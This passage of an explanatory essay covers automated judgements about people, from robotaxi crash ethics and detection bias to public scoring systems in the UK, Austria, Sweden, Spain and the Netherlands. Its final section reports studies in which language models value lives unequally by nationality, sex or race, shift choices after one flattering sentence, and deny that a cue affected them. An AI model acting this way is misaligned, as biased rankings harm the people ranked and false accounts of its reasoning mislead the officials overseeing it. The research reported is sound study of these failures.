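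Geisslinger and his colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with one that protected only its own car. The comparison showed that changing a planner's weights can shift risk between a car's occupants and the people around it. A simulation can't show how many injuries the planner would prevent on real roads. But this one is enough to answer the strongest version of the claim that the choice never arises, because the weights affect who is more likely to be hurt even though the car doesn't pick a victim.

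*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, proposes that cars should behave differently around road users who suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road. A car might slow down for cyclists or give them more space, even if this leaves less space for others. It might do the same for young children, because they are less predictable, and for people in wheelchairs or with poor sight.

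Under this recommendation, cars would take account of personal features that rule 9 would forbid them to use in an unavoidable accident. The recommendation and the rule are compatible only if there is a clear moment when an ordinary drive becomes an unavoidable accident, and Bonnefon and colleagues say this moment may be hard to identify. Suppose a car passes between a child on the left pavement and an adult on the right, and moves 30 centimetres to the right to give the child more room. A second later, both step into the road. The car can't avoid both, and it hits the adult because the adult is now closer. The child's age affected who got hurt, even though the car never compared the two people after the crash became unavoidable.

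The expert group accepts results like this. It regards a car's behaviour in a dilemma as acceptable by default if the car followed the ethical and legal principles up to the crash and could not reasonably have prevented the dilemma. It allows extra protection for a group of road users only if there is evidence that they are at high risk and that cars can detect them reliably, and if the measure does not raise the total harm to other road users above its current level.

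These conditions are sensible, and they limit how much risk a car may move from children to adults. But they give no reason to treat age differently from sex. About 70% of the pedestrians who die on American roads are men. If men turned out to do much less than 70% of the walking, the test of harm relative to time on the road could favour giving men more space than women. Anyone who wants to protect children this way without ranking people by sex needs a further reason. One such reason is that children's behaviour creates a danger that a driver can reduce by slowing down, while a driver can predict very little about what pedestrians will do next from their sex.

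### Whether ignoring age treats people equally

A car that ignores age can behave the same way towards two people and still put them at very different risk. Suppose a car passes ten million 30-year-olds and ten million 80-year-olds at 40 km/h and hits one in every 100,000. It hits 100 people in each group, but by Monfort and Mueller's formula it seriously injures or kills about 25 of the younger people and 59 of the older ones. To make those two numbers equal, it would have to hit the older people less than half as often as the younger ones.

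Whether this counts as equal treatment depends on what people want to be equal. Rule 9 prevents a car from giving old people's lives less weight, but it doesn't reduce the extra risk they face because the car treats everyone as average. A car that slowed down for everyone would reduce this risk without using anyone's age, though its passengers' trips would take longer.

Unequal detection is a more basic problem, because a planner can't protect somebody the car hasn't detected. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Martim Brandao tested 24 of the best detection methods of the time on photographs he had labelled by age and sex. All 24 missed children more often than adults. The average difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

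A larger study by Xinyue Li and colleagues found the same problem in newer systems. They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images with 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, the detectors missed children 19.67 percentage points more often than adults, and people with dark skin 7.52 points more often than people with light skin. In the later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the gap for children is 20.14 points. The revised summary no longer includes the skin-tone figure, but reports significant differences in detection between men and women at night.

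The evidence on skin tone is therefore less settled than early news reports suggested. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found a gap of about five percentage points that neither the time of day nor people blocking one another from view explained. The result for children is more consistent across studies. It is also easier to explain, because children take up less of the picture and probably appear less often in training images.

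These researchers tested detectors on individual camera images. Commercial robotaxis usually have several kinds of sensor and many chances to notice a person they are approaching. If a car missed a child in 40% of images and an adult in 20%, and the misses were independent, it would miss the child in ten images in a row about once in 10,000 times, and the adult about once in ten million. But the misses are not independent, because a child who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. The studies therefore show that developers should check for this problem, but not how many more children a robotaxi would hit.

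None of these detectors had a rule that made children less important. Their results are a form of indirect discrimination, and a ban on weighting people by age would not affect it.

### Checking for bias with forbidden data

Li and colleagues could measure the gap only because people had labelled each pedestrian in thousands of images as a child or an adult, judging by appearance. A manufacturer that removed every reference to age from its data could not find out that its cars failed to detect children. A rule against using a trait can therefore keep people from noticing the unfairness it was meant to prevent.

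A company could partly avoid this conflict by keeping labels such as age in its testing laboratory and never giving them to the car. The German law forbids a car to weight people by personal features when lives are at stake, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from labelling test images by age. EU data protection law is stricter about racial origin than about age or sex, but the AI Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as racial origin, under safeguards, to find and correct bias.

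This separation doesn't work when the car itself has to recognise children so that it can slow down for them. The car then has the information, and the manufacturer has to let one part of the software use it while keeping it from the part that handles unavoidable crashes. Deleting the word "child" from that second part would not be enough, because it could still use height as a proxy. But banning the use of height outright would be unwise, because height affects where the car would strike a person.

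An inspector could test whether a car uses age by simulating a crash in which it must hit either a child on the left or an adult on the right, then swapping their positions. A car that ignores personal features should hit whoever is on the same side both times. If it hits the adult both times, it is using age or a proxy for it. The inspector needs to know the people's ages, even though the car must not use them. The test applies the anonymity condition from the debate about counting lives.

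The test could catch a preference that nobody had written down. It couldn't guarantee that a neural network would behave the same way in scenes the inspector hadn't tried, such as at night or in the rain, but it would be more informative than a manufacturer's declaration. Existing advice supports such inspections. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend auditing the algorithms for unwanted effects, and the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted to allow self-learning systems only if they did not undermine its rules.

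### What robotaxi companies say

Robotaxi companies have recently talked much more about how often their cars crash and how they avoid crashes than about whom a car would hit. In October 2025 an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the American robotaxi company Waymo, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. She thought it would. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) criticised her for being too ready to accept some deaths in return for saving other people, when transport policy could aim to end road deaths.

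Mawakana's answer was about the total number of deaths. Someone could agree with her that a safer fleet is worth having even if it sometimes kills, and still insist that it must not choose its victims by age. The critics have a point, though, that lower speed limits and safer crossings would protect people of every age without any car having to classify them.

According to Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Waymo described in December 2025 how it combines fast and slow forms of AI to predict what other road users will do, and called the resulting decisions "demonstrably safe". Predicting what a child will do may well require recognising a child, so such a system has a legitimate use for information about age.

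In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit the child. The car was not choosing between the child and another person. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation, partly into whether the car should already have been going more slowly because it was near a school and children were likely to be there.

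## How far automated judgements about people have spread

Police forces, benefit offices and hospitals were scoring people by formula before driverless taxis opened to the public. Spain began grading the danger to women who report violent partners in 2007. Sweden's benefits agency introduced a fraud model in 2013, and British transplant officials started offering livers by a calculated score in 2018. Automated ranking of people, the feared last step in a slide that begins with letting cars decide when to brake, therefore came first and did not result from driverless cars.

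That counts against the simplest causal argument, in which cars start ranking people and others follow. But a critic could still claim that a scoring system tends to grow once officials depend on it, or that each system makes the next one more likely. The best test is what happened to systems that already treated people differently by age or sex.

### A liver score that favours older patients

When a donor dies of brain-stem death in the UK, a formula ranks most of the adults waiting for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the quantity it ranks them by:

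transplant benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre estimated which of its patients needed one most. A working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Nobody intended the new system to favour older patients.

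The new formula uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor. It covers only the next five years, because longer records weren't available when the scheme began. A hypothetical example shows that this limit can reverse the order of two patients.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
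| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime, but the older one gains twice as much when only the first five years are counted, because the younger patient would have lived through three of those years anyway.

The real predictions follow a similar pattern. In a modelling exercise based on patients assessed in Edinburgh, the formula predicted a median of 263 days of survival without a transplant for people aged 60 or over, and 861 days for people aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it predicted about 1,600 days for both groups, not far below the five-year ceiling of 1,826. The predicted benefit was therefore nearly twice as large for the older patients, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease.

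In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for changes, arguing that the five-year limit underestimates how much younger people gain. One patient who supported their case was too ill to work by the second year of waiting for a transplant, and got one at 39 after more than three years.

A longer horizon would help younger patients, but it might not put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had a transplant with those who did not. The survival gain was 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those over 70. These averages also cover a limited period, and the patients without transplants may have differed in other ways. Still, people in their thirties and sixties seem to gain about equally, far from the two-to-one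 advantage in the British formula.

Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average for a liver transplant than patients over 60, according to NHS figures first reported by the BBC and cited by TechInformed. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, younger patients already waited longer before 2018, and the gap has since widened. The formula seems to have enlarged an inequality that doctors' own choices had produced.

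In return, the scheme was supposed to save lives. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* criticises it but accepts that follow-up studies found it saved more lives than the old one. The latest monitoring figures are less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the years before the change and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Some of those years included the pandemic, which makes the comparison harder.

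Officials have accepted that the scheme needs to change. In September 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS* welcomed a draft official review that recommended no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, basing the score on need, and letting patients appeal. Derek Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow. By 2026, managers were preparing to redesign the system, which had begun by giving older patients an advantage.

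### Job prospects in Austria

A system at Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, sorted job seekers into groups with a high, medium or low predicted chance of finding work. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes how each group had access to different support. The AMS planned to concentrate expensive training on the middle group. People with high chances would probably manage without it, and people with low chances would get cheaper counselling.

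Here age and sex were written into the formula. Jürgen Holl, Günter Kernbeiß and Michael Wagner-Pinter published one version in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). It adds up points for each trait and converts the total s into a probability of holding a job for at least 90 days in the next seven months:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The reference case, a man under 30, starts with 0.10 points. Being 50 or over takes off 0.70 points, much more than the 0.14 taken off for being a woman. Caring for someone takes off another 0.15, but only for women. With everything else equal, a man under 30 has a 52% chance, a woman under 30 has 49%, a man of 50 has 35% and a woman of 50 has 32%.

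Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, replied to the outcry that the model reflected existing disadvantages in the labour market. He may well be right, and an accurate forecast doesn't give a woman's interests less weight, any more than predicting a fracture from someone's age does. But if employers turn down women of 50 because of their age and sex, using an accurate forecast to allocate training money extends that discrimination to training.

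A lower score was not always a disadvantage, though. A woman whose lower score moved her from the high group to the medium one would have gained access to more training. People near the bottom had the most to lose, because a drop of a few points could move them out of the group on which the AMS meant to spend most. Older workers were more likely to be in this position.

Over the next five years, rulings on the system changed several times. The data protection authority ruled against it in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court soon lifted the ban, and *Automated Decisionmaking*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that national use could begin the following spring. But a higher court overturned that judgment and ordered a new review. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that on 1 September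 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found no breach of data protection law. The court relied on the fact that advisers interviewed every job seeker and could correct the result. Whether officials in that position actually correct results is a separate question.

The AMS's court victory changed nothing in practice. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete the data and that the project is over. The dispute was about data protection, so the judges did not decide whether it is fair to subtract points for being a woman.

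### Fraud checks in Sweden

Swedish parents can claim a benefit for days they stay home with a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to give claimants a risk score, and a high enough score triggered an investigation.

In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of the results. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, they found that the system wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without degrees. It was also bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

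The word "wrongly" is important, because a group can be flagged more often simply because more of its members break the rules. Suppose a system examines 10,000 honest women and 10,000 honest men, and flags 300 of the women and 150 of the men. An honest woman then has twice an honest man's chance of an investigation, and differences in cheating can't explain it. (These numbers are invented, but this is the kind of unfairness the journalists reported.)

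The agency answered that the system complied with Swedish law and that everyone entitled to the benefit would get it, whether or not they were flagged. This is only a partial defence, because an investigation is a burden even for someone who is cleared. The agency also declined to reveal how the system worked, in case people learned to evade it. Outsiders could therefore measure the result for women but could not tell whether the model used sex itself or a proxy such as income. Anna Tenje (2025), the minister responsible, wrote in *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728* that equal treatment is a basic principle of public services and that she assumed the agency was applying the law correctly.

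The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation into the model in June 2025, and the agency replied in September that it had stopped using it about a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) therefore closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped to check the model against the EU's new AI rules. It said it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now supplied data on absences that should make the checks fairly accurate.

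### Police protection in Spain

VioGén, the Spanish system, differs from the others because it exists to protect only women. Spain's law on gender violence covers women attacked by male partners or former partners. When a woman goes to the police, she answers a series of questions, and software uses her answers to assign a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. Women in the system compete with one another for officers' time.

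Such a score responds to a danger that falls mainly on one group, much as a car slows down near children, so few people would call it a ranking of human worth. But a woman whose score is too low may lose protection she needs.

*The New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom had been assessed as being at negligible or low risk. Madrid's regional government says that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025, allegedly by partners or former partners, had been classed as low risk. It has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires.

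These figures are alarming, but they don't show that the score is useless. Suppose 85,000 women have a low rating and a one in 10,000 chance of being killed, while 15,000 have a higher rating and five times that chance. The expected number of killings is 8.5 in the first group and 7.5 in the second. More than half of the victims would have a low rating, even though the score had correctly identified the women in greater danger. The example also suggests that a low rating should never mean no protection.

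Age is harder to assess. Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de Seguimiento Integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2026) lists 1,312 active cases with victims under 18 at the end of May 2026, of which 1,026 were rated low risk, 256 medium, 30 high and none extreme. To find out whether the score underestimates the danger to girls, someone would have to compare how often girls and women with the same rating are attacked again.

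*Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government made a major update to the system in January 2025, in response to scrutiny of how well it worked and how heavily officers relied on it. VioGén remains in use, and more authorities are joining it.

### Looking for function creep

Function creep means that a system approved for one purpose gradually acquires others. The causal argument predicts this kind of growth, so the argument is stronger if these systems took on new purposes, weighed more traits or lost human checks because people already relied on them.

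The American program COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will offend again, fits the prediction well. Its developer, Tim Brennan, told ProPublica for *Machine Bias* (2016) that he hadn't designed it for sentencing and had wanted to stay away from the courts, but had gradually softened on its use there. Judges came to see its scores when passing sentence. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed this in *State v. Loomis*, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court also accepted that the program took account of sex, reasoning that this made the predictions more accurate.

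COMPAS came to be used for a more serious kind of decision, with a protected trait still among its inputs. Its earlier use plausibly made this move easier, because a court could consult an existing tool without paying to develop one. This is what one would expect from Volokh's account of falling costs.

The four European systems give the argument less support.

| System | New purpose | Traits considered | Formal human checks | Position in 2026 |
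|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK liver score | None found | One factor dropped | Surgeons may still refuse a liver | In use, redesign under way |
| Austrian job forecasts | None found | No expansion found | Advisers could correct them | Abandoned |
| Swedish fraud model | None found | Secret | No reduction found | Out of use |
| Spanish risk score | Also estimates the risk of killing | Questionnaire revised | No reduction found | In use, more authorities joining |

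The liver scheme had the best opportunity to grow, but it mostly didn't. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped made up about a quarter of the transplants in its first seven and a half years. Administrators could have extended the formula to these livers in that time, but each one still goes to a transplant centre, which can choose any patient on its list, just as before 2018.

Academic discussion has gone further. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers adding forecasts of patients' behaviour, and mentions that the British score has already brought outcome predictions into the allocation of livers. Adding the forecasts, it explains, would get more benefit from scarce organs. Rizzo and Whitman describe this kind of chain of arguments. If the aim is to maximise survival, and a patient's drinking affects survival, the reason for using the British score is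 also a reason for using predictions of drinking. But the British review has moved towards allocating livers by need instead.

Of the four, Spain shows the clearest growth. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) lists five earlier instructions on the police protocol, dating from July 2007 to 2019. The 2019 version added warnings about children in danger and a second scale to identify cases with a higher risk of killing. Regional authorities have also joined. In January 2026, the official gazette published an agreement to bring in Extremadura's units (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma*, 2026).

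More people now use VioGén, and it estimates more things, but its purpose has stayed much the same. Another agreement, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026) in May, still describes a tool for pooling information about violence against women and grading the risk so that police can protect them. To show a slippery slope here, a critic would need evidence that police use the scores for something else, such as deciding which women to believe.

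Officials can also adopt similar systems independently, because any agency with millions of claims and too few investigators has a reason to look for a cheap way to choose which ones to investigate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to vet benefit payments. Computer Weekly reports that the department's own assessment of February 2024 found significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age.

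The Swedish agency's plans show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In a 2025 report to the government, Försäkringskassan named discrimination as a risk of AI, but warned that doing nothing was also risky and clearly stated that it aimed to use AI more. A government inquiry has since proposed that the agency develop its handling of data. Sweden's human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, welcomed that proposal in its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, but warned of discriminatory results. By March 2026 the agency had produced another report for the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, on increasing its ability to use AI.

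So the agency gave up one model but kept the ambition behind it. Perhaps twelve years with the model had given it staff and habits that made later projects easier. But the government was asking for these reports, and it would have wanted fewer mistaken payments even without the old model. Nobody has measured how likely the later projects would have been without it.

Imitation would be better evidence of a slippery slope, because one country's system would then have helped to cause another's. Spain's interior ministry has shown VioGén to delegations from France and Paraguay and, on 19 May 2026, to a committee of the British Parliament. These visits alone don't establish that any of those countries copied it, and a country that copied VioGén to protect women would hardly have reached the outcome that slippery-slope arguments warn about.

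### Systems that governments stopped

A Dutch case shows that delegation can be reversed. SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let public bodies combine their records on people's work, taxes, housing and benefits to find likely fraud. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. Outsiders could not check how the system reached its results, and the judges saw a danger that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The government did not appeal.

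Amsterdam tried from the start to prevent bias in Smart Check, a program meant to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that the city consulted experts, left out age, sex and nationality, and tested for bias before using the program. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality too often, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, covering nearly 1,600 applications, the program instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women too often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and Amsterdam ended the project.

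Smart Check never used sex as an input, but women still fared worse in the pilot, so banning the use of that trait would have made no difference. It mattered that the city measured the results for each group and was willing to abandon a project it had worked on for years.

Two of the four systems in the table have also gone out of use, which counts against the idea that authority given to a machine can't be taken back. But the reversals needed outside pressure. Judges stopped SyRI, a regulator halted the Austrian system, and the Swedish agency withdrew its model after journalists had exposed the results and while a regulator was investigating. Systems that nobody sues over or writes about are much less likely to appear in a table like this, so it probably makes reversal look easier than it is.

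Lawmakers can also bring back a rejected system in another form. The 2020 ruling ended SyRI but left Dutch lawmakers free to try again with more safeguards. In 2024 parliament passed a wider law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data-sharing partnerships between public bodies and companies.

### Whether people would judge more fairly

Defenders of automation can fairly ask what these systems should be compared with. The doctors and officials who would otherwise decide have prejudices too.

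*Sjuk och (o)likabehandlad* (2024) examined how caseworkers at Sweden's benefits agency handle sick pay. People born outside Europe were more likely to have their claims rejected, even after the analysis accounted for their work situation and what their doctors had written. Rejection rates also differed between men and women, but that difference disappeared in the fuller analysis. Going back to caseworkers therefore won't by itself produce equal treatment, though this doesn't excuse the fraud model, which dealt with another benefit.

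Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared people and a machine more directly in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges in New York decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law they must consider only the risk that the defendant won't come back to court. The researchers trained a program on past cases to predict that risk. It could use the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, but not race or sex.

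Testing the program was difficult because nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have returned to court. But some judges are much more lenient than others, though they see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the lenient judges' releases, let the program choose additional people to jail, and compare the result with that of the stricter judges.

By their estimate, following the program could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. It could also have achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

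This is strong evidence that a machine can judge a narrow risk better than experienced people. However, the study was a simulation, and real judges might overrule the program in the wrong cases. The study also doesn't settle whether using age was fair. A 19-year-old who goes to jail because other 19-year-olds miss their hearings might reasonably object, even if the prediction is accurate on average.

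The other part of the defence is that people can inspect and correct a formula. Anyone could read in the Austrian documentation that being a woman lowered a person's score by 0.14 points, whereas an adviser who thinks less of women's prospects may not realise it. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) reprints the Spanish questionnaire, so outsiders can argue about particular questions. In Britain, correcting the formula for allocating livers was far quicker than changing the habits of every transplant surgeon in the country would have been. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) published a letter in *The Lancet* called *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and two months later NHS Blood and Transplant set one of the formula's factors, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

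But how easily a formula can be corrected depends on its owners. The Swedish agency kept its model secret. According to PSC Support, British officials still hadn't made some agreed adjustments to the liver scheme in September 2025, after more than five years. During that time the same weights applied to every patient on the list, whereas a biased surgeon affects only one hospital's patients.

The charity PSC Support says doctors' remaining discretion has been a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The formula gave these patients low priority for the livers it allocated, but their own transplant centre could offer them one of the others. The charity wants centres to keep that power until there is proof that the new scheme doesn't put one group at a disadvantage.

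## How language models value lives, and how readily people defer to them

The Austrian job formula took 0.14 points off a woman's score because its designers wrote that number into it. Nobody writes such numbers into a large language model. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and then to follow instructions, after which it can draft a letter, summarise a medical record or answer a moral question. If a hospital administrator pastes in six patients' records and asks whom the doctor should see first, the model may well rank them, even though nobody designed it for triage, chose which traits it could consider or approved its ranking.

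A general-purpose model can take age or sex into account without anyone deciding that it should, whereas critics of self-driving cars usually imagine that somebody will one day decide to add them to the program. The same model can also be used in many fields at once, because a hospital, a welfare office and a carmaker may all rent it.

### Turning choices into exchange rates

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied how language models rank outcomes. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which the model would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because a model with no preference sometimes keeps answering "A".

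They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for answers that vary. The chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ turns the gap into a probability, which is 50% for a gap of zero and about 84% for a gap of one. A computer finds the values that best fit the model's answers. If the fit is good, a single ranking predicts most of the model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, whose choices also contradicted each other less. In the largest, the chance of a circle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, was below 1%.

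To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of people, b_X is the utility of saving one of them, and a_X measures how much the number matters. Because utility depends on the natural logarithm (ln) of N, saving ten people instead of one adds as much utility as saving 100 instead of ten.

As an invented example, suppose a model's curves for countries A and B both have a = 0.5, with b = 0 for A and b = 1.15 for B. Saving one person from B then has a utility of 1.15. Saving N people from A has the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N = e^2.3, so the exchange rate is about ten people from A to one from B. If the spreads make the denominator of the first formula 1, the model chooses to save one person from B over one from A about 87% of the time.

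Now suppose a is only 0.25 for both countries. The model still favours B 87% of the time when one life is at stake on each side, but the exchange rate rises to about 100 to one. The number of lives has little effect on this second model's choices, and it would save ten people from A over one person from A only about 72% of the time. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias between countries, from low sensitivity to the number of lives, or from both.

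Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued American lives less than Chinese ones and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones, and it valued one atheist about as much as ten Christians. They report that the same model may answer that it favours no country when asked directly. The online magazine Pirate Wires, which has strong political opinions, highlighted the most quoted figure from this work, about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life.

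### Sex, race and age

Pirate Wires (2025) also published a repeat of the experiment that used models available that October and added race, sex and immigration status. All the models leaned towards saving women over men, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two thirds of a woman's, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman's life as much as those of more than four men. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives at about a twentieth of the others. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex.

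A single blogger did this work, using the same forced choices as the original. One result also suggests that the models were reacting partly to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the phrases describe the same people.

The finding on sex has some independent support. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports that all six models it tested rated violence for the sake of a greater good as more acceptable against a man than against a woman. When no greater good was at stake, the models' ratings of harassment, abuse and torture differed little between male and female victims. People in the Moral Machine also leaned towards sparing women, so the models may have learned an attitude common in human writing.

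There is less evidence on how models weigh age. *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) describes models that sacrificed several people to save one "special" person, such as a child or a scientist. Its scenarios were varied and rather theatrical, and DeepSeek sometimes saved a vault of artifacts instead of people. Sacrificing several adults for one child goes further than favoring the young when numbers are equal, but a few such dilemmas can't establish how often models do this.

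### When a model may decline to choose

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, varying only the response scale. A four-point scale, which forced the model to lean towards one country or the other, produced a ranking much like the original. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose the middle for every pair of the 11 countries.

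Many people also chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it as an option. But a model's forced ranking and its neutral answer are harder to reconcile. Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the ranking is real and that developers trained the model to give the neutral answer out of politeness. Khan and colleagues think the model constructs its answers to suit the format, so neither answer reveals a stable preference. Both readings fit the data. Either way, the same model, once deployed, can treat everyone equally or rank them by nationality, depending on which answers it is allowed to give.

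*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on value choices in which they could answer that the options were equal or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of those neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *When the Top Answer Decides* similarly gave models phrases with no clue to the speaker's sex. One model guessed "girl" 85% of the time when it had to guess, but chose "can't tell" for every phrase when it could.

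If six patients are waiting for one doctor, triage software has to put them in some order, even if the underlying model would call it a tie if given that option. Results from forced choices may therefore be a fair guide to how a model would behave as a sorting tool, though they are a poor guide to how it would answer in conversation.

A *Utility Engineering* co-author later wrote online that the exchange rates came much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. A hospital might still turn reasoning off to save time or money.

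### What one sentence can do

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer families of models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which of two groups to save. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a cue, usually a single sentence such as "It would make me really happy if you favored" one of the groups, and repeated the test with the cue favoring the other group.

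A cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the questions without a cue changed it by only 1.1 points, so the effect wasn't just noise. About 18% of the significant effects were in the opposite direction to the cue. For example, when DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people, it normally saved the old. After a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six out of eight trials.

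Models' explanations of their own behaviour were also unreliable. When the researchers asked afterwards about cues that had backfired, in 78% of cases the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. An official who asked the model to explain its ranking could therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

These results show a weakness in the swap test for cars, in which an inspector exchanges the child and the adult to see whether the decision changes. In 44% of the cases where a model chose both groups about equally without a cue, a clear difference appeared once cues were added, because the model was easier to push towards one group than the other. A model could therefore pass the swap test but favour the rich once a user expressed an opinion.

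One kind of cue resembles a precedent. The researchers showed models three earlier choices that favoured a certain group even though it was smaller. These examples had an especially strong effect when the models reasoned before answering, though they sometimes shifted choices in an unexpected direction. Offices often put past cases into a prompt to keep new decisions consistent. If those cases favoured one group, the model might extend the pattern to people no official had meant to rank.

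### Whether the rankings guide other behaviour

If a model really cared more about some lives than others, that preference should show up in tasks other than a quiz. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit the models' rankings of religions, animal species, countries and policies. The rankings predicted new choices about 94% of the time, so the models were consistent.

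The researchers then asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would save lives that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prize compared 8,400 pairs of texts. The text written to save the higher-ranked lives won 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Telling the model to try hard had a much larger effect, as texts written under that instruction won 76.8% of the time.

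This is good evidence against the more dramatic reading of *Utility Engineering*, in which models pursue a hidden plan to help some nations over others. It is less reassuring about triage. A sorting tool can put a patient last without any motive, just by tending to choose one description over another, and the models still had that tendency. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice on charitable donations did follow their measured preferences. Advice is closer than essay writing to what an official would ask for.

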